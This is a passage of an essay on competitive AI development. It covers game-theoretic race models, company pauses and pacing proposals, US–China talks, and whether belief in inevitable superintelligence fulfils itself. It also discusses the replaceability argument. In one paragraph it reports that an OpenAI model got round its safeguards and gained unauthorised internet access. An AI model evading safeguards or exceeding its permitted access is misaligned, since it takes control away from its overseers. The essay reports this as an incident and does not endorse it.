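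These percentages come from invented skill levels and aren't forecasts. The harm in the model comes from information about skill, though, so inspectors could still be useful if they checked how careful each team was without revealing how close it was to winning. Public test scores already reveal a good deal about how close each team is.

In 2020, The Anh Han and three colleagues modelled developers who copy whichever strategy has been working best. A developer can follow safety rules, or skip them and go s times as fast, at a risk r of losing everything. When the prize is large and close, developers who skip the rules take over unless r is above 1 − 1/(3s), although all developers would do better following the rules once r is above 1 − 1/s. If s is 1.5, competition spreads behaviour that hurts the competitors themselves at risks between 33% and 78%. Enforcing the rules would help in that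 range, but above it careful developers win without enforcement. The calculation ignores harm to everyone else, so the public would want the rules enforced at much lower risks.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests how players behave in a related game, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) attributes to Domingos and Han. A race lasts nine rounds on average, and players earn more in every round by cutting corners. Two players who are always safe can each expect to earn 59. Two who always cut corners can each expect 68, but each may lose everything at the end. If that risk is above about 13%, both would do better to be safe. According to the title, falling behind made players act less safely. An agreement among AI developers may therefore depend most on whoever is in second place.

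Newer papers disagree about which game describes AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) classes races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, so the same companies could be playing both. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each either race or pause. It finds that self-interest could lead both to a moratorium, depending on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence and uncertainty about the technology. It also cites Katzke and Futerman, who argue that a race makes loss of control and war between great powers so much more likely that restraint is the only sound strategy.

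We can't tell from the models which table describes our situation, because nobody has measured the danger. But they suggest that convincing evidence of danger would do more to help competitors reach an agreement than appeals to goodwill would. Racing makes that evidence harder to share. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research.

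### A world with one decision-maker

Competition could also end badly without any disaster. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating everything people care about. In one, minds save effort by handing more and more of their thinking to specialised modules that aren't conscious, until nobody is left to experience anything. In another, conscious minds survive, but those that spend time on hobbies, art or friendship lose out to those that only work.

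Bostrom's remedy is to change what evolution rewards, for example by taxing minds that only work and subsidising the others. A country that did this alone would fall behind, so he argued that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy would be enough. That requires a singleton, which could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code that everybody shared and enforced.

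A singleton could also enforce a permanent ban on superintelligence. Bostrom's list of possible singletons includes a superintelligent machine, but that one would come too late to prevent superintelligence.

Many people would consider a world government worse than the competition it was meant to stop. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that contact with freer and richer countries helped undermine the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century. A world government would have no such neighbours, so if it became tyrannical, it could last much longer. Even a well-meaning world government could keep a bad policy for centuries, because there would be no other country to show that something else works better.

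The same worry applies to far more modest proposals. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who complains that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control its kill switch. An alliance that only licensed the largest training runs would be less frightening than a world state, but it would still need inspectors everywhere, and its members would have to resist using it for other purposes.

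### What makes agreement easier or harder

Few parties would have to sign an agreement today, because few companies can build the most capable models. Even fewer supply the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that train AI, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Governments that controlled those two companies' exports could find out where most of the chips went and then inspect the data centres, which are too large to hide.

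But governments currently use the chip supply to try to win the race. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said that of the controllable factors that could let China close the gap, advanced chips and the tools to make them are the most important. Anthropic also argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. Restricting China's access to chips may well slow it down, but it also gives China a strong reason to build a chip industry that foreign inspectors can't monitor.

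The biggest threat to a permanent ban is that training needs fewer chips as software improves. If software kept becoming three times as efficient each year, as it has recently, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years and two in ten. A ban would slow this down by stopping many of the experiments that lead to better methods. But even at a much slower rate, training would eventually need too few chips for inspectors to detect it by counting large data centres.

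Models that anyone can download make stopping harder, because nobody can recall them and each one gives latecomers a better starting point. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei puts Chinese models no more than six to 12 months behind American ones in most cases. If American developers stopped alone, their rivals could catch up within about a year. The rivals might then push further, though the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this danger is smaller than Amodei suggests.

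Competition law is another obstacle, because governments normally punish rivals who agree to hold back a product. The Chinese version of UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that a joint slowdown could count as collusion between competitors. According to UA.News, OpenAI asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. A government that wants a slowdown can easily remove this obstacle by ordering one itself.

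### Companies that paused alone

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In both payoff tables, a developer does worst when it holds back while the other races, and Anthropic was refusing to promise to do that.

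Yet both leading companies paused some of their work later in the year. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models in September, after one of them got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI said the pause set it back against competitors.

Anthropic slowed down without an incident prompting it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems.

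Smaller research continued during the delay, according to UA.News, and Anthropic released two updated models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The article objects that nobody outside the company can check either the original date or the new one. It accepts that the schedule probably did change, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in its stock market filing, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

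These pauses show that managers under intense competition can still decide to stop a training run, which counts against the idea that competition leaves them no choice. But they are poor evidence that anyone can prevent superintelligence. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Armstrong and colleagues' model would roughly predict a delay shorter than the usual lead.

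Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to help build more capable ones. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait almost laughable. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would be needed once self-improvement took off. Six such waits would add up to 84 days. A wait would still limit how fast development could go. If each generation had to build the next and training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year and a 90-day wait only four. That limit could matter a great deal for safety in a fast takeoff, but it would not prevent superintelligence.

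### Attempts to slow down together

In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI developers asked for something more ambitious. Their "Pacing the Frontier" letter called on the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. The letter left open when to use that capacity. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers may build AI above a given level of capability.

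In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

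Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let in evaluators, which is a bigger commitment than endorsing a slower pace. This promise matters more for the no-stopping premise than six weeks without a training run, because any lasting agreement will need inspectors whom rivals believe. But thezvi writes that the evaluators haven't received the same access as an employee, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A rival or a foreign government may reasonably question how thoroughly Accenture will inspect a company that is paying it.

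Later in September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press described it in a headline as an agreement to "self-police". Because signatories can leave without penalty, it doesn't change the payoffs in either table, though it may make using evaluators more normal across the industry.

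A law could change the payoffs. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes five principles for one. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the proposal would let regulators block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and an agency would set capability thresholds that no developer could pass without matching improvements in safety. If Congress passed such a law, a US agency would have the legal power to make developers stop.

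Some critics distrust calls for regulation that come from AI companies. The American Conservative argues that heavy rules would protect Anthropic and other incumbents from newer companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is making AI more dangerous and that regulation can change the incentives, but he doesn't want the companies to write the rules. The risk that regulation would create a cartel is a serious concern for prices and power, but a cartel could make stopping easier or harder. An agency could supervise three licensed companies more easily than thirty, but three very rich companies could also capture the agency more easily.

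OpenAI's proposal addresses superintelligence most directly. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before its models could pass each limit, and the limits would rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggested measuring intelligence by how accurately a model predicts text. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that laboratories calculate this differently, which makes their results hard to compare. OpenAI also said it would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control by building it. It didn't explain what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

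None of this binds China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown in September on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei thinks, an agreement among democracies can't be enough.

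Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two governments did agree that month to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes plans for a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents and for exchanges on how to test advanced models before release. These measures would not by themselves limit AI development. But a channel for warnings can come before a treaty, as it did when the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972. At the present pace of AI, a nine-year gap like that would be a long time.

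American developers give other reasons besides China for carrying on. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because its benefits are great, and because he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A treaty that China kept and inspectors could check would address only the first reason. In the payoff example, a developer that estimates the danger of racing alone at 10% will race even if it is sure its rival won't.

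## Does believing in inevitability help to bring it about?

In the more dangerous of the two payoff tables above, both developers would rather hold back together, but each races if it expects the other to. The belief that somebody will build superintelligence anyway could therefore lead somebody to build it. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

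In that example, the belief determines the outcome only at intermediate levels of danger, where each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

### How a belief can fulfil itself

Robert Merton, the sociologist who studied multiple discoveries, coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His example was a solvent bank that fails because its depositors expect it to and withdraw their money. He used the term for beliefs that are false to begin with, so critics who apply it to the belief that superintelligence is inevitable need to show that nobody would build it without that belief. It's easier to argue that the belief makes superintelligence arrive sooner.

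Expectations can also get a project funded. Suppose a project needs $6 billion from each of ten investors. If all ten pay, each gets back $9 billion, but if anyone stays out, the rest lose their money. Investing is then worthwhile only if the chance that all the others will pay is above two thirds. Ten investors who are confident that the others will pay will fund the project, and ten who doubt it won't, even if the technology is the same. But if the technology can't work, confident investors will just lose more money.

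Something similar probably happened with computer chips. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that Moore's law, the exponential rise in the number of transistors on a chip, is one of the long-run trends that a theory of technology has to explain. The trend may have continued partly because chip companies expected it to. From the 1990s they published shared roadmaps of when each improvement was due, and a company that expected its rivals to keep to the schedule had to keep up. The pace still slowed when transistors became very small and very expensive to improve.

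The atomic bomb shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can help bring a technology about. In 1939 Leo Szilard and other refugee physicists, who feared a German bomb, persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt. By 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the German project stayed small. The Americans didn't know this and kept going. Somebody would probably have built a bomb eventually, but the fear of a German one made it happen sooner.

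### Do people act on it?

Most of the research shows only that people call AI inevitable. It is much harder to show that saying so changes what anyone does.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes 15 hours of testimony from six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. It identifies three main themes, one of which is that AI is inevitable. William Dally of the chip company Nvidia, for example, said the AI genie was already out of the bottle. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach concludes that the idea of inevitability directly affected how senators saw their role.

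The quotations don't show this. Senator Cory Booker used the same genie metaphor in the first hearing and Dally used it in the third, so Booker can't have got it from Dally's testimony. Blumenthal had his own reason for doubting that a pause would happen. He thought AI had become a gold rush with few law enforcers. He hadn't given up on regulation, and in September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring licences for developers of the most advanced models. Leach also doesn't count how often each theme came up, so it's hard to tell how typical the quotations are.

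Leach finds it contradictory that companies call AI unstoppable and also warn that strict rules would hold it back. But both claims can be true if rules only delay AI or move the work to another country.

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) closely reads two essays from late 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, and calls them "teleological", meaning that they present AGI as where history was already heading. Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and puts an "Intelligence Age" next, and he reduces decades of disputed research and investment to "deep learning worked". The reading is less convincing for Amodei, because his line about where humanity was heading, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", is about democracy and the rule of law, not AGI.

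Barkett argues that two rivals wouldn't write such similar essays unless their position in the industry pushed them to. Two essays are a very small sample, though, and the two men may share ideas because Amodei used to work at OpenAI. Barkett acknowledges that this method can't show whether the essays persuaded readers.

Governments use similar language. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes a 2022 study in which Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable. Bareis and Katzenbach think this language makes it hard for governments to back out, because once they have invested money and made promises, they need results. That is plausible, but a government that had already decided to spend the money would also have reason to call AI inevitable.

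Oldenburg and Papyshev compare texts by MIRI, Marc Andreessen and DAIR, a research group critical of the AI industry. They say that all three schools of thought treat AI's path as predetermined. Yet they also report that MIRI wants governments to halt or strictly limit the most dangerous work, and that DAIR wants people to be free to refuse harmful systems. A group can expect AI to become very powerful if developers carry on and still believe that they can be stopped.

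### How confidence spreads

Fisher and Severini trace the belief from Vinge to *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book by the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who later ran Microsoft's AI division. The most ambitious version comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who accepts that each technology eventually levels off but argues that one that improves faster then takes over, keeping overall progress exponential. He expects people to merge with machines in the mid-2040s.

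His critic Theodore Modis replies that growth that looks exponential may be the middle of an S-shaped curve that will flatten. Modis's own forecasts from such curves can also be wrong. In 2005 he estimated that internet use would level off at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

Fisher and Severini also describe how a forecast can seem to have more support than it does. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts instead. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised, and many of them may have got their expectations from writers like Vinge and Kurzweil. If so, the surveys partly repeated the arguments Bostrom had rejected instead of testing them. Altman, Elon Musk and Bill Gates then endorsed the book.

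### Evidence about conduct

In a 2012 experiment, psychologists Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons tested whether people are more accepting of a change when it is certain. They told participants about a plan to lower speed limits in cities. Those who read that the change was definite liked it more than a comparison group did, while those who read that it might not happen liked it less. So calling AI "inevitable" might reduce opposition, while calling it "likely" might increase it. However, a lower speed limit is a much smaller change than superintelligence, and the experiment measured people's attitudes rather than how they voted.

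Many Americans feel powerless over AI as individuals, but the public doesn't seem to have given up on regulation. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, nearly six in ten American adults said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. Almost as many worried more that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

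The best evidence comes from the AI companies. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 former OpenAI employees, including Amodei, founded Anthropic. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models describes the company as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier.

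Altman was trying to win Musk's support, so his stated reasons may not have been his real ones. Google might also have reached the same point alone. Still, people who said they couldn't prevent the race added two of its strongest competitors, which probably made it faster.

### "If I don't, somebody else will"

The founders of these companies also drew a moral conclusion, that it was acceptable or even good for them to take part. The general form is the replaceability argument:

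1. If I refuse to do this work, somebody else will do it.
2. So refusing won't change the result.
3. So I do nothing wrong by doing it.

Drago quotes Barnett and colleagues as saying that the only real choice is whether to "hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it. He calls this view *technocalvinism*, after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before birth who will be saved. He defines it as the idea that technology is preordained, so nobody is to blame for building it. He adds that Mechanize is recruiting and needs talented people to believe this so that they will join.

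Drago also argues that people who truly thought something was inevitable wouldn't need to work for it. That doesn't follow, because they may want it sooner. Marx thought capitalism would fall, but he also thought that people who understood this could "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". Barnett and colleagues similarly say that barriers can delay a technology but not prevent it. But if people can bring full automation forward by working on it, they can also delay it by refusing to, so the second step of the replaceability argument fails.

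Mechanize's founders argue that full automation is desirable as well as inevitable. In *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi thinks they are wrong but says he understands why people with their beliefs would start the company. The founders expect AGI to be fairly far off and don't think speeding it up makes the dangers harder to manage. Barnett does see a serious danger for workers. Drago quotes his guess that there is a one in three chance wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years. Mechanize answers that most people could live well on investments, government payments or charity.

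The replaceability argument matters most to people who fear the result and want to take the job anyway, because those who think the result will be good don't need an excuse for helping.

### How replaceable is anyone?

Suppose a researcher would bring superintelligence forward by 40 days if she joined a company. If she refuses, the company has an 80% chance of finding a replacement, who would contribute three quarters as much. The replacement's expected contribution is 0.8 × 0.75 × 40, or 24 days, so her refusal delays superintelligence by 16 days. The delay is longer if the replacement leaves a rival developer that can't easily fill the gap. If the replacement would otherwise have worked on safety, her refusal could do more harm than good.

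Drago says very few people can advance frontier AI. He cites reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was turned down, and then added another $500 million. A company wouldn't offer that much to someone it could easily replace. Most employees are easier to replace individually, but not all at once. If a thousand researchers each keep working because one of the others would take their place, the work gets done. If they all refused, the company would have to look elsewhere and might not find anyone as good.

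Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, when it became clear that Germany wasn't building a bomb. His colleagues tested a bomb about seven months later, so his departure had little visible effect. If many of them had left with him, the project might well have taken longer.

The argument is stronger if the replacement would do more harm. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more eagerly. Anthropic's bet has the same structure. It depends on the company being safer than whoever would have taken its place, and on someone else taking that place if Anthropic didn't. George would fill a job that already exists, but a new company adds a competitor,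 and in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each extra team makes the race more dangerous.

### Who is to blame?

Even if refusing would change nothing, the third step of the argument doesn't follow. A thief who takes an unlocked bicycle is still a thief even if somebody else would have taken it an hour later. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a man who decides to do something, unaware that another man would have made him do it if he had hesitated. The first man couldn't have avoided doing it, but he still seems responsible, because the other man never had to step in. An AI researcher who is free to refuse has even less of an excuse.

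A strict utilitarian, who judges an action only by its consequences, would disagree and tell George to take the job if that leads to fewer weapons. Williams objected that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, in a way we are not for other people's. Utilitarians can reply that by refusing, George would put his own moral purity ahead of the weapons' victims. But the utilitarian argument justifies taking the job only if doing so reduces the harm, so "it will happen anyway" isn't enough.

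### Convenient claims can be true

Believing in inevitability is comfortable for people who build technology. Miessler, in *There Is Only One Technology*, says he likes the idea that people are just moving through a tech tree because it "takes the guilt and blame out of the conversation". Kulveit suspects that people who have staked their careers and fortunes on replacing human labour will work hard not to see that they have a choice. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) points to the lecture fees and book contracts that predictions of inevitability bring.

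People who benefit from a claim may still be right, so their interests are a reason to check the evidence rather than reject the claim. The same applies to the critics. Drago runs a company that makes an alternative to full automation, so he benefits if talented people believe that an alternative can win.

Dafoe, who works for a frontier developer, warns against the opposite mistake. He told 80,000 Hours that people trying to shape history shouldn't have "a naive model of what's possible". If the system cancels out their efforts, they will have wasted work that could have made a lasting difference elsewhere. He suggests that they could, for example, develop safety measures early, as engineers could have done by inventing the seatbelt before the car.

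This is good advice, but following it requires accurate odds, and calling superintelligence inevitable treats a small chance of preventing it as zero. Suppose a campaign for a ban has a 5% chance of success and would do 100 units of good, while a campaign for safety standards has a 50% chance and would do 8. The ban is worth 5 units on average and the standards 4, but someone who thinks a ban is impossible will choose the standards.
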